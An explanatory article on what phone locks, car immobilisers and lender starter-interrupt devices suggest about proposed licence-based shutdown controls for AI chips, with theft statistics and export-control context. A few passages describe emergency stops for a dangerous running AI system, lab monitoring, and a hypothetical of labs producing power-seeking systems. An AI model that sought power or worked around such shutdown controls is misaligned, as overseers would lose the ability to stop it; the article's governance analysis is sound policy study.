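# What phone and car kill switches teach about shutdown controls in AI chips

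## What is a kill switch, and what would one in an AI chip be for?

A kill switch is a built-in mechanism that makes a device unusable, either on command or when authorisation is missing. Many people have one in their phone or car. A stranger who erases an iPhone usually can't set it up again, and most modern cars won't start without a key that the car recognises. Some American car lenders can stop a borrower's car from starting. Researchers have proposed something similar for the specialised chips that train and run advanced AI. This shutdown control would be a kill switch built into the chip or its firmware (the low-level software stored on a device that controls its hardware), and it would stop the chip or slow it sharply.

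No one has yet built a kill switch for AI chips to the standard its proponents want. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty ways of governing AI through hardware and classes off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Phones and cars, by contrast, have had locks for years, and thieves have had strong reasons to defeat them. How far that experience applies to AI chips depends on design details and on who is trying to stop whom.

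### The four parts

Every kill switch has four parts. The trigger is the event or decision that sets it off. The channel carries the command or authorisation to the device. The block is the set of functions the user loses. The recovery route is how a lawful user gets the device working again. A flaw in one part can make the others ineffective. For instance, if recovery is painful, owners will disable the kill switch, and even a strong block will then have no effect.

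California wrote all four parts into law for smartphones. *Section 22761* of the California Business and Professions Code (2017 text) applies to phones made in or after July 2015 and sold in the state. The trigger is a request to lock a phone that is out of its owner's hands, and the channel is a message that must be "successfully communicated to the smartphone". The block covers voice calls, texts, web browsing and apps, but not calls to 911, public emergency alerts or calls to an emergency number that the owner has chosen in advance. An authorised user who gets the phone back must be able to restore it. The lock must also survive a factory reset, so that a thief can't unlock the phone by wiping it. During set-up, the phone must prompt its owner to turn on the lock, but the owner may decline.

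Apple's version, Activation Lock, stops an erased iPhone from being set up again without the owner's account. According to Apple's *Use Find My and Activation Lock for lost devices*, it turns on automatically with Find My, Apple's service for locating lost devices. Apple's activation servers then store a record linking the phone to the owner's account, and anyone who wants to turn off Find My, erase the phone or reactivate it needs the account password or the device passcode. The lock works even if the owner doesn't notice the theft or respond to it.

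A car immobiliser, which electronically prevents the engine from starting without a recognised key, has a much shorter channel. UN Regulation 116 requires it to set itself without any extra action by the driver, for example within a minute of the key leaving the ignition. To drive away, the driver supplies a code with a keypad, electronic key or remote control. A keypad must allow at least 10,000 codes and an electronic device at least 50,000. The immobiliser blocks the car either by disabling circuits such as the starter, ignition or fuel supply, or by interfering with a control unit that the car needs to run. Recovery is so easy that drivers barely notice it. For safety, an immobiliser may never apply the brakes, and it may not set itself while the engine is running, except in certain vehicles that are standing still with the parking brake on.

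A lender's remote lock and an immobiliser can both stop a car from starting, but the immobiliser is the one the driver wants. *Under the Hood* (Belles), a report in the car-finance trade press, describes "starter-interrupt devices", which either beep or prevent a car from starting. The lender decides when to trigger the device, so the driver has to go through the lender to get the car working again. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that supervises consumer lending, accused car lenders of using these devices unfairly. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) lists the practice among the illegal conduct that the bureau's examiners found in debt collection and repossession.

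### AI chips and export controls

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI chips" to mean high-end chips made for data centres and aimed at AI work. Data centres are large buildings full of networked computers with a heavy supply of electricity. Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images and AI researchers took up around 2010 to 2012. Training a model means running huge amounts of data through it while adjusting its internal numbers. Large models need thousands of chips working together for this, and using the finished model takes chips as well.

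AI chips are used on a very different scale from phones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that a leading developer typically uses more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Yet as of 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced were high-end AI chips. A rule for AI chips could therefore leave nearly every other electronic product alone, and it would apply to a small number of very large owners.

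Governments take an interest in AI chips because the other ingredients of AI, such as datasets and algorithms, are easy to copy and therefore hard to control. A chip is a physical object, and as Sastry and colleagues point out, a seller can refuse to supply it. Few firms can make these chips. Nvidia dominates design, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates manufacture, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

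The United States already uses this position. In October 2022 and again in October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the government's export-control office, restricted sales to China of chips above set performance levels. These rules apply at the point of sale, and what happens afterward is harder to govern. Ansari lists three things the controls depend on but don't provide: a way to check who is using a chip after the sale, a way to spot chips that are moved on through third countries, and a way to stop a barred buyer from getting the same computing power over the internet.

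Diversion, the movement of a controlled chip to a buyer or country not allowed to have it, was still a problem at the end of 2026. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, senators pressed Nvidia's chief executive on how many of the company's chips may have reached China, and how they may have got there, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). Renting is a separate gap, because the chip stays where its lawful owner put it and nothing is smuggled. Until a new American rule addressed the practice, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

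Some proposals to close these gaps don't involve a kill switch. Location verification checks where a chip is, through timed signals, software reports or inspection, without disabling it. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, takes this approach. Its supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund describe it in *The Chip Security Act* as forbidding kill switches, but the passage they quote only rules out reading the bill as requiring one, which is weaker than a ban.

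### Why a chip would have to fail closed

A fail-open device keeps working until someone tells it to stop, while a fail-closed device stops working when authorisation is missing. The remote lock in California's statute is fail-open, because a phone that never receives the message keeps working. Activation Lock adds a fail-closed step against thieves, keeping an erased phone unusable until someone supplies the owner's credentials. A parked car with an immobiliser is also fail-closed, although the regulation is designed to prevent the device from engaging while the car is being driven.

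A kill switch in an AI chip can hardly rely on receiving an "off" signal. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) observes that there is no reliable way to send one to a chip whose location is unknown and which may be shielded and offline. Even when the chip's location is known, its owner controls what information reaches it and could block any order to stop, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). The leading proposals therefore let the chip run at full speed only while it holds a digitally signed licence that someone must keep renewing. The authority stops the chip by not renewing the licence.

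This solves the problem of the blocked signal but creates another, because the chip cannot distinguish a broken connection from a refusal. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore contact by satellite or carry new licences to the site on a storage device. A week-long licence would let a compliant data centre keep running through an outage of up to a week, but it would also let a data centre that broke the rules keep computing for up to a week after the authority decided to cut it off. If someone destroyed every copy of the keys that sign the licences, the chips would be permanently unusable, so Petrie wants backups of the keys kept in several places.

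### Who holds the switch

The switch holder is the person or body able to trigger the kill switch, who may be the owner, the maker, a lender or a government. With a phone lock, the holder is usually the owner and the adversary is a thief. California could let owners opt out because most of them have no reason to. The legislature foresaw that others might want to use the lock, and it made any government request to cut off communications this way subject to a separate section of the state's Public Utilities Code.

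The same kind of lock can give control to someone other than the person using the device. Apple also offers a version of Activation Lock in which an organisation, such as an employer or a school, controls the lock on the devices it owns. The person carrying the phone cannot remove the lock alone. There is little wrong with this, since the organisation owns the phone.

A government-held control on AI chips would widen that gap a great deal, because its target may be the lawful user. Chip security has mostly meant protecting users from outsiders, but under these proposals, O'Gara and colleagues write, "the users themselves could be attackers". The immobiliser regulation sets a standard roughly suited to a car thief with a few minutes in a street, requiring that nobody be able to defeat the device quickly and unnoticed with cheap tools. The owner of a data centre has years, a private building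 and perhaps a staff of engineers.

Nvidia drew this distinction when it rejected "find my phone" as a model for a chip kill switch. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that the company said the comparison "doesn't hold water" and pointed out that the phone feature is optional. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in opposing a kill switch, but it is right about the distinction. An optional lock never has to resist its own owner, so the success of optional locks is poor evidence that compulsory ones would work. The distinction doesn't settle whether a compulsory lock would be a good idea.

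Some designers would share out the power to disable chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe a security processor, sealed in with the chip, whose rules might be set by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. They also suggest a minimum set of computations that the chip could still run after losing its licence, which they compare to a "bill of rights". Ansari still thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept one authority being able to switch off their chips.

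### Three different jobs

People who argue about AI kill switches often have different uses in mind, and those uses have different requirements. The most familiar use is to make stolen or diverted chips worthless. O'Gara and colleagues suggest licences for chips going to countries with a high risk of theft or re-export, so that a chip in the wrong hands would shut down or run at reduced capacity. Phone locks have the same purpose, and in both cases the hope is that people won't bother to take something they can't use. But phone theft has a victim who wants the phone back and can report it, whereas when a buyer passes chips on to a forbidden customer, both sides want to keep the deal secret. The licence issuer needs some other way to learn which chips have been diverted before it can withhold their licences, so this use of a shutdown control depends heavily on location verification or something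 like it.

A shutdown control could also enforce rules on lawful owners. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body set quotas of computation and grant or deny renewals according to current risk, legal status and compliance with safety protocols. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues give the example of a developer that must pass an audit before a very large training run and would lose its licence for breaking a regulation. Companies might also want this power. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who breach Nvidia's terms of service by linking large numbers of its gaming chips for AI training. The closest consumer equivalent is the lender's lock. The owner is identifiable, has paid for the chip and may think the rule is mistaken.

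A kill switch could also be used in an emergency, to stop a dangerous AI system that is already running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that no such switch exists, because a powerful system runs across many computers at once. Companies instead have layers of monitoring. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, an automated monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The same article describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that would not run without a valid licence. This would put the control in the hardware, below the software, but it would work only if countries with access to the chips made sure that all the most advanced ones had it.

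Of the possible uses, an emergency stop is the least like existing phone and car kill switches. The UN regulation generally bars an immobiliser from engaging while the engine runs, because a car losing power in traffic can kill people. An emergency stop for AI would have to shut down chips while they are running, and do it in time, which is difficult with a design whose licences last for days. A delay of days might be tolerable in Petrie's example of an urgent case, where a leading laboratory discovers that a standard way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems capable of making bioweapons, and governments need to halt that kind of work everywhere.

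So a fall in phone theft, however large, would not show that a chip lock can restrain a determined owner or halt a runaway system. For each job a chip lock might do, we need to check whether each condition that made consumer locks work also holds for AI chips. Activation Lock relies on Apple's servers to tie each phone to an account, and on owners being content to leave the lock on. An immobiliser relies on the thief being short of time. Both let the lawful user back in easily. A data centre under a government licence might meet some of these conditions but not others.

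## Did smartphone kill-switch laws reduce phone theft?

Smartphone theft fell sharply in several big cities after Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. Over roughly a year, iPhone robberies fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, and thefts of all smartphones fell by 39% in London. California's kill-switch law applied only to phones made from July 2015, so it can't explain a fall that began almost two years earlier, although officials who had campaigned for kill switches credited the technology and later the law. The lock itself probably helped, but it's hard to say how much, because police were also putting more officers where thieves worked, and other crime was falling too.

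### What California and Minnesota required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 962* (2014) required a lock that could survive a factory reset or a downgrade to an older operating system, and that stopped anyone except an authorised user from reactivating the phone on a wireless network. The bill covered phones that run apps and can use LTE, the fourth-generation mobile standard, or its successors. It excluded basic phones, tablets, laptops, e-readers and second-hand sales. Companies could keep selling models introduced before 2015 if they couldn't reasonably re-engineer them.

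A seller who knowingly broke the rule faced a civil penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone, and only public prosecutors could sue to collect it. The penalty applied to the retail sale, so a maker that sold through other people's shops faced less risk of a penalty than the shops did. If hackers found a way around the lock, the seller was liable only when the maker or software provider had already warned that no patch or other fix would work.

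The owner could turn the lock off at any time, and only the owner or someone the owner had chosen could do so. The bill's text requires phones to prompt the user to turn the lock on during set-up, but doesn't require it to be on from the start, so a user who skips the prompt may end up without a lock. The California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection's *Bill Analysis* (2014) instead describes an "opt-out" system, in which the lock comes on unless the user declines it.

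Minnesota had acted three months before California and required much less. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 241--S.F.No. 1740*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2014, a new smartphone must either come with some "antitheft functionality" or be able to download it, free of charge. The law doesn't define that functionality, and it has no reset test, no prompt at set-up and no penalty for selling a phone that doesn't comply. MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014) reported a complaint from Sean Hollister, a writer at The Verge, that the law was toothless and didn't require a kill switch. That seems right, since a phone able to download a free tracking app would arguably comply. The wording was unchanged in the 2025 edition of the state's statutes.

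Minnesota was much stricter than California with dealers in used phones. Its law mainly aimed to make stolen phones harder to sell, whereas California's aimed to make them useless. Minnesota dealers must record the seller's identity document, pay by cheque or electronic transfer, film sellers and refuse to buy from anyone under 18. A dealer who intentionally breaks these rules commits a misdemeanour.

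### How Activation Lock works

Before Activation Lock, a thief could erase a stolen iPhone and sell it as an ordinary second-hand phone. Apple's Find My iPhone service let the owner track the phone or erase it remotely. Erasing it protected the owner's data but did not lower the price the thief could get, and might even have saved the thief from having to erase it.

With Activation Lock, a thief could no longer make a stolen iPhone usable just by erasing it. The *Joint Report on Smartphone Antitheft Functionality*, which Minnesota's law required the wireless industry to write, describes the process. The owner first enrols the phone in Find My iPhone. If a thief later erases the phone, they can't reactivate it without the owner's username and password. An owner who gets the phone back can sign in and restore it.

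Activation Lock closed a gap in the industry's other main defence, a shared database of stolen phones that American networks finished building in November 2013. Networks could use the database to refuse service to a stolen phone, but Mark Leno, the state senator who wrote California's bill, argued that American databases were no use once a phone had gone overseas. Activation Lock doesn't need a foreign network to cooperate, because the phone checks with Apple wherever it is.

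Other makers lagged behind. By early 2015 Samsung offered its Reactivation Lock on most versions of the Galaxy S5 and some versions of the Galaxy Note 3, but the owner had to turn it on. Google's tool for Android, the operating system on most rival phones, could locate, lock or erase a phone. Microsoft was promising that by July 2015 it would have a lock that survived a reset.

### How the industry came round

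In June 2013, officials and consumer advocates formed Secure Our Smartphones to push for kill switches. Eric Schneiderman, New York's attorney general, George Gascón, San Francisco's district attorney, and Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, came to lead it. Their joint announcement, *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London due to kill switches*, presents Activation Lock as Apple's response to their campaign. But Apple released it only three months later, so the company had very likely started work on it before the group formed.

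Mobile carriers were harder to win over. Gascón told reporters in 2013 that AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile had rejected a kill switch that Samsung had proposed. Verizon denied it, and its spokesman said that no manufacturer had yet made such a tool available and that Verizon would support a free one, according to WRAL TechWire. Schneiderman and Gascón suspected that the carriers were protecting their profits. In their *Joint Statement Released From A.G. Schneiderman and D.A. Gascón*, carried by Long Island Exchange, they called this, if true, "even more egregious" than the refusal itself. William Duckworth, a statistician at Creighton University, later estimated that kill switches could save American consumers $3.4 billion on replacement phones and insurance. Companies that sold these stood to lose some of that revenue, which gives the carriers a possible motive but doesn't show that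 they acted on it.

In February 2014 Leno introduced his bill. On 15 April CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, announced a voluntary commitment to offer a free anti-theft tool on phone models first made after July 2015. The tool would wipe the owner's data, lock the phone, prevent reactivation and let the owner reverse all this if the phone was recovered. Apple, Google, Samsung and Microsoft signed, as did all four carriers Gascón had accused.

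The commitment let makers either preload the tool or offer it as a download, and did not require them to turn it on. They had to prevent reactivation only "to the extent technologically feasible". Minnesota's law, signed a month later, gives makers the same choice between preloading and downloading, and the industry, in its report to the state, presented its own commitment as the way to comply. The law therefore added little to what companies had already promised.

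California's bill required more, and much of the industry opposed it. A coalition of companies and business groups told the California Assembly Committee that there was "no proof" a mandate would deter more theft than the industry's own measures. The coalition also objected that a mandate would take away customers' choice and subject manufacturers to different rules in different states. CTIA, Motorola, Nokia, Huawei, Sprint and T-Mobile registered as opponents. The governor signed the bill on 25 August 2014.

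Companies applied California's rule everywhere, so the feared patchwork of state rules didn't arise. A maker without a compliant phone would have lost access to the huge Californian market, and once it had built the lock, it had little reason to remove it from phones sold elsewhere. Gascón said in early 2015 that the industry would fit the technology to phones nationwide, Bay City News reported. Williams, in *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction*, said the law was leading to kill switches in phones sold worldwide. The law doesn't deserve all the credit, since the voluntary commitment already covered the whole country, but it added a deadline backed by penalties and a requirement that the lock survive a reset.

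### The case against a mandate

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, accepted that phone locks could reduce theft but opposed requiring them. In its letter to the committee, EFF (2014) argued that a mandate would "lock in" whatever tool a maker chose. It said customers could already pick from more than thirty security products, and that if every phone came with a mediocre one, a better one might never attract buyers.

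This worry is weaker for this bill than for technology mandates in general, where it is reasonable. The bill let makers meet the standard with hardware, software or both, and allowed other companies to offer additional tools. An ordinary app usually disappears when a thief erases the phone, so a lock that survives a reset has to sit deeper in the phone than most outside developers can reach.

EFF also worried about who might use the lock. Its staff remembered the 2011 protests around BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, when the authorities cut off wireless service. California had since restricted such shutdowns by law, and the phone bill relied on that law to limit government use of kill switches. EFF thought the bill would remove a practical barrier and leave only this legal one, which was due to expire at the end of the decade. The group also complained that the bill didn't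 specify who could activate the lock. The final text describes what must happen "once initiated" but still doesn't specify who may initiate it.

Activation Lock would work poorly for silencing a crowd, because it affects a phone only when someone tries to reactivate it. But California also required a lock that could disable a phone by remote message, which is what EFF feared. Owners could opt out, which gave them some protection, though EFF doubted many would, since users rarely change default settings.

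The bill's sponsors were relying on the same habit of leaving settings unchanged. A lock that people have to find and turn on would protect few of them. Consumer Reports later found that only 46% of the people it surveyed had set a four-digit PIN or anything stronger on their phones. The sponsors reasoned that a thief can't tell by looking whether a phone has the lock enabled, so once nearly all phones have it, stealing any phone is no longer worth the risk. The committee's analysts compared this to vaccination, where 80% to 95% of people may need the vaccine before a disease stops spreading.

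The comparison with vaccination is a little misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stolen phone sells for $300 unlocked and $50 locked. A thief expects $300 if no phones are locked, $175 if half are, and $75 if nine in ten are. The expected payoff falls steadily as more people turn on the lock, so even an optional lock should deter some theft, including from people who haven't turned it on. Near-universal use might push the payoff so low that most thieves give up. The sponsors' argument supports turning the lock on by default more strongly than it supports a law, since a maker can change a default by itself, as Apple did in September 2014. The argument also doesn't address EFF's fear of government misuse.

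### What the police recorded

Secure Our Smartphones, which had a stake in the result, published most of the early theft figures. Claims Journal (2014), an insurance trade publication, reported that iPhone robberies fell 38% in San Francisco and iPhone thefts fell 24% in London between the six months before Activation Lock and the six months after it. Samsung had no comparable lock for most of that time, and crimes involving its phones rose 12% in San Francisco and 3% in London. In New York, iPhone thefts fell 17% in the first five months of 2014 while Samsung thefts rose 51%, according to The Register's *Cellphone kill switches kill cellphone snatchers*.

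Officials released comparisons over longer periods in February 2015. *London and New York reaffirm their global crime fighting partnership* (Mayor of London, 2015) gives London's figures, which cover robbery and theft from the person and combine all makes of smartphone.

| City | Period | iPhones | Other phones | All smartphones | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Six months before and after the lock | −38% | Samsung +12% | – | Claims Journal |
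| London | Six months before and after the lock | −24% | Samsung +3% | – | Claims Journal |
| New York | First five months of 2014 | −17% | Samsung +51% | – | The Register |
| San Francisco | 2013 to 2014 | −40% (1,559 to 936) | −2% (809 to 792) | −27% (2,368 to 1,728) | Bay City News |
| New York | January 2013 to December 2014 | −25% | – | −16% | Mayor of London |
| London | Year to September 2013 and year to September 2014 | – | – | −39% (51,530 to 31,297) | Mayor of London |

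The figures for other phones in San Francisco come from subtracting iPhones from the total.

News reports often gave a larger drop for London than the 39% found by comparing whole years. NDTV's *Smartphone Thefts Drop in London and US With Anti-Theft Kill Switches* reported that thefts fell by half in London, while iPhone thefts fell by 40% and 25% in the American cities. But the London figure covered all smartphones and measured the fall in the monthly average since around the time of the lock's launch. Comparing whole years is safer because one bad month can't distort the starting point.

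The six-month comparisons have a similar weakness, since they compare spring and summer with autumn and winter, and phone theft is seasonal. The Behavioural Insights Team, which analysed London police data for the British government, found that reported thefts dip in summer and again at Christmas. San Francisco's yearly figures avoid this problem, but Activation Lock was already available in the last months of 2013, the "before" year, which would make the lock look less effective than it was.

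Like the police figures, a national survey suggested that phone theft fell. Consumer Reports' *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015) estimated that thieves took 3.1 million phones from Americans in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014. The magazine warned that it had changed its survey method slightly, which could account for some of the drop. The California committee's analysis also gives two different figures for Consumer Reports' 2012 estimate, 2.1 million and 1.6 million. The survey is decent evidence that theft fell nationally in 2014, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

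### How much was due to the lock?

California's mandate can't have caused any of the falls in the table, because it covered only phones made from July 2015 onward. Turning the lock on by default can't have caused most of them either. Apple did that with iOS 8 in September 2014, and as PYMNTS pointed out, the city figures largely cover the period before then. London's year of lower theft ended that same month. If the lock caused these falls, it did so while owners still had to turn it on themselves.

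The best evidence that kill switches reduced phone theft is that iPhone robberies in San Francisco fell by 40% in 2014, while robberies of other phones barely changed. Extra patrols or a general fall in street crime should have reduced robberies of all phones, not just iPhones.

Displacement, the shift of theft from protected devices to unprotected ones, could explain part of that gap. If thieves who would have taken iPhones took Samsungs instead, the harm moved from iPhone owners to Samsung owners. But the Samsung increases started from a low base. Elmer-DeWitt (2014) noted in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple* that iPhones remained by far the more popular target. San Francisco's counts for 2013 support this. Even if every phone other than an iPhone had been a Samsung, a 12% rise over half a year would have meant about 50 more robberies, while a 38% fall in iPhone robberies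 would have meant about 300 fewer. Samsung thefts might also have risen because more people were carrying Samsungs.

The general fall in crime is harder to rule out as an explanation. Williams reports that robberies and thefts of all kinds fell 22% in San Francisco in 2014. If phone robberies would also have fallen 22% without the lock, the city would have had about 1,850 of them instead of 1,728, so the lock prevented about 120. If iPhone robberies would instead have fallen 2%, as robberies of other phones did, the lock prevented about 590. The lower estimate is probably too low, because the citywide total includes phone robberies, so their decline contributed to the 22% fall. The higher estimate is probably too high, because any thieves who switched from iPhones to other phones would have made the fall for other phones smaller.

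Policing also contributed to the decline. San Francisco's transit agency credited a public awareness campaign and more officers on buses and trains for an 88% fall in smartphone thefts there, according to KQED. In London, the mayor's office gave part of the credit to Operation Ringtone, in which police sent plain-clothes officers to transport hubs and music venues.

No one seems to have published a controlled study of the locks or of the laws that required them. *Stop Thief! How data can help prevent mobile phone theft* (Ruda, Bradon and Halpern, 2014), by members of the Behavioural Insights Team, comes closest. It compares daily thefts of Apple and Samsung phones in London before and after iOS 7, the software update that introduced Activation Lock, and reports that over 100 days Apple thefts went from roughly double Samsung's to about 1.5 times as many. A reader who checked this against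 the chart noticed that the two companies' lines had different scales. By his reading, Apple thefts fell from about 155 a day to 120 while Samsung's stayed between 40 and 50, so the ratio went from about four to one to about three to one. Either way, the ratio fell by about a quarter. iOS 7 also nudged owners into setting a passcode, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of Activation Lock.

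An official estimate was lower. The Home Office's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014) used the same London police data and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Mobile Phone Theft Victims Top 740,000*, found 3 to 15 fewer thefts a day after the launch of iOS 7 and new iPhones. Thefts in London fell by about 55 a day between the two years in the table, so even 15 a day would account for only about a quarter of the drop. The data stopped in January 2014, though, and the effect may have grown as more owners turned on the lock.

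Even these rough estimates were possible only because victims report stolen phones to the police. Diverted AI chips have no victim to report them, so a government would find it harder to tell whether a shutdown control was working.

California's law might have done more for Android phones, whose makers were slower to act. Google announced a reset lock in October 2014, but Consumer Reports found that Android phones still generally lacked one in June 2015, a few weeks before California's deadline. Gascón later reported that San Francisco's smartphone robberies fell 22% between 2015 and 2016 and were down 50% since 2013. Given the 2013 count, that works out to about 1,520 robberies in 2015 and 1,180 in 2016. On these figures, more than half of the three-year fall had happened by the end of 2014, before the law took effect. The decline slowed to around 12% in 2015, then picked up again in 2016.

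That pickup is the best sign that the mandate itself had some effect. It came when an effect would be expected, as people replaced old phones with new ones that had to include a lock, and it was larger than the 8% fall in larceny across the city that year. But Gascón's figures for 2016 don't separate iPhones from Android phones, so we can't tell whether the drop was in the phones that the law changed. ABC7 News' *Smartphone theft down in San Francisco, but not on BART* (2017) also reported that thefts hadn't fallen on the rail system, where passengers presumably carried much the same phones as everyone else in the city.

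Reported phone theft in London fell by about another 20% in 2015, but that didn't settle the matter either. In February 2026, long after locks had become standard, the city announced £4.5 million more for a crackdown, according to the Mayor of London's *Mayor outlines major crackdown on mobile phone theft* (2026). Some thieves evidently found even locked phones worth taking.

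## Why were locked phones still worth stealing?

Locked phones were still worth stealing because people would still pay for them. Thieves took about 81,000 phones in London in 2024, compared with 51,530 smartphones in the year before Apple introduced Activation Lock. The two counts may not cover exactly the same offences, but the lock had not ended the trade in stolen phones.

A thief can profit from a phone without getting close to the shop price. In 2025 Darren Scates, the technology chief of London's Metropolitan Police, told MPs that stolen phones sold on the street for £300 to £400, when new ones cost £1,000 to £1,300, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Police have since seen Snapchat adverts offering children up to £380 to steal one iPhone, with a £100 bonus for stealing ten, according to The National's *Apple global security change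 ‘protects phones from being stolen’* (2026).

### The warning from network blocklists

Before locks became standard, the main defence was the network blocklist. American networks completed a shared one in 2013. A blocklist identifies each handset by its IMEI, a 15-digit number, so changing the SIM card doesn't help a thief. If every network in the world shared its list, a blocked phone wouldn't work on any of them.

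Few networks used the international database of stolen phones, which had existed since 1996. Farrell (2015), in *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, cited an industry count from 2012 in which only eight countries had all their networks connected to it and another sixteen had some. The main destinations for smuggled phones had little or no blocklisting. Domestic blocklists also missed some stolen phones, because victims without insurance had little reason to report a theft and criminals could change a phone's identifying number. Farrell cited an estimate that at least 5% of the phones in use in Britain had altered numbers.

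Farrell, a criminologist, expected kill switches to run into similar trouble. The American bills required that an owner who recovered a phone be able to undo the lock, and Farrell reasoned that a criminal might find a way to undo it too. The warning was a good one, though Farrell had no data on kill switches and wrote only a few paragraphs about them. Unlike blocklists, Activation Lock didn't depend on foreign networks, but it still had to let the owner back in. A permanent lock would have avoided that weakness, but people who reported a phone stolen and later found it couldn't have used it again.

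Blocklists still failed to stop many stolen phones from working abroad. Scates said in 2025 that the system run by the GSMA, the mobile networks' trade body, covered about 10% of the world's operators, with poor coverage in most of Africa, the Middle East and the Far East. The system worked fairly well in Britain, which was probably why most stolen phones now left the country.

### What happened to 4,177 stolen iPhones

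The Metropolitan Police gave Apple the details of 4,177 stolen iPhones to find out where they went. The force's *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts* reports that 70% had Activation Lock enabled and that 84% later connected to Apple's network. Of those that connected, 80% did so overseas (about 2,800 phones, or two-thirds of the sample), most often in Algeria, followed by China.

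The lock didn't keep most locked phones off the network. Even if every unlocked phone in the sample reconnected, at least 54% of the sample must have been locked phones that also reconnected, which is more than three-quarters of all the locked phones.

Criminals had not necessarily broken all those locks. Gary Davis, a senior director at Apple, told the MPs that an iPhone contacts Apple's servers when someone sets it up, and Apple then decides whether to activate it. A phone switched on in Algiers may therefore have connected even if Apple refused to activate it. The published figures don't separate successful activations from failed ones. A signal from abroad also doesn't show that anyone is using the phone. Steve Race, one of the MPs, could still track his stolen phone to Algeria after he had blocked and wiped it.

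A reconnection proves that someone had the phone, switched it on and, in most cases, had got it out of Britain. Smugglers would be unlikely to keep exporting phones if they couldn't sell them in some form. But the police claimed more than this, describing the phones as "being used abroad". Commander James Conway, who led the force's work on phone theft, told MPs that around 75% of the exported phones were back in use, and extrapolated from the sample to stolen phones in general. At the same hearing, Scates said the police were still trying to learn how many phones stayed whole and how many ended up as parts.

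A phone that never reconnects is ambiguous too. The lock may have made it worthless, or someone may have sold its screen.

### Parts, passwords and threats

A locked phone can still be sold for parts, because a software lock doesn't damage the screen, camera or battery. Dion Price, whose company Trustonic sells phone-locking services, told the committee that a screen from a top iPhone can be worth several hundred dollars, and estimated that 7% to 9% of stolen phones worldwide go for parts. Apple suggested the trade was more important, saying it had seen "significant" reuse of parts it believed to be stolen. Price had a reason to play down the parts trade, since his product can't prevent it, and Apple had a reason to emphasize it, since it was resisting a demand that concerned whole phones.

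In the autumn of 2024, Apple extended Activation Lock to phone parts by linking them to the owner's account. Katarina Zotovic, a digital forensics analyst, told MPs that, as she understood it, a linked part still works in another phone, but less well. If so, the change makes stolen parts less valuable, but not worthless.

Criminals can also get the passcode from the owner, for example by watching them enter it in a bar before taking the phone. According to Malwarebytes' *Stolen iPhones could soon be worth a lot less to thieves* (2026), a thief with the passcode could until recently defeat the lock by erasing the iPhone and removing the owner's account. An unlocked phone can also give a thief access to the owner's money. Conway described a smuggling network that got into victims' bank and cryptocurrency accounts and took an estimated £5.1 million. Four of its members were convicted in 2024.

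As locks improve, criminals have more reason to target the owner after the theft. By October 2026 the police had early data suggesting this was happening. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026), criminals were posing as trusted organisations to get victims' passwords, and sometimes threatening the victims.

### The best remaining buyer sets the price

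Dealers sell each stolen phone wherever it earns the most after costs. The street price therefore depends on the most profitable outlet still open, and closing less profitable ones makes little difference.

To use made-up prices, suppose a working phone is worth £500 in London, £450 in Algiers after smuggling costs, and £120 for parts. A blocklist that closes the London market lowers the phone's value by only £50. A lock that also closes the Algiers market lowers it by another £330. If smugglers can get half the locked phones working and have to sell the rest for parts, a locked phone is worth £285 on average, which is still enough to make stealing it worthwhile. Even with a perfect lock, the phone is worth £120 unless something is also done to stop the trade in parts.

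So a lock reliably deters theft only if it removes the resale value everywhere the goods can go, and the same would apply to smuggled AI chips. The National reports that a phone stolen in London is worth more in countries such as China because it lacks the restrictions that governments there impose. Phones could be on sale abroad within days, sometimes for more than they cost new in Britain, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met warns tech firms to act now on phone theft*. Closing only the British market to these phones would hardly affect what a thief could earn.

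Price had seen a similar pattern among phone companies. When one company in a country adopted Trustonic's locks, he said, thieves took six to nine months to work out that its phones had no resale value and then moved on to its competitors. Theft fell across the country only when the other companies locked their phones too. This is a salesman's account, mostly about theft from shops and warehouses and fraud by people buying on credit, but it fits the economics.

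Zotovic raised the possibility that organised gangs would respond to lower prices for stolen phones by stealing more of them to make up the lost income. She offered no evidence for this, and lower prices should deter thieves who could earn a living another way. But if she is right about some gangs, halving the value of a stolen phone could prevent much less than half as many thefts as making it worthless would.

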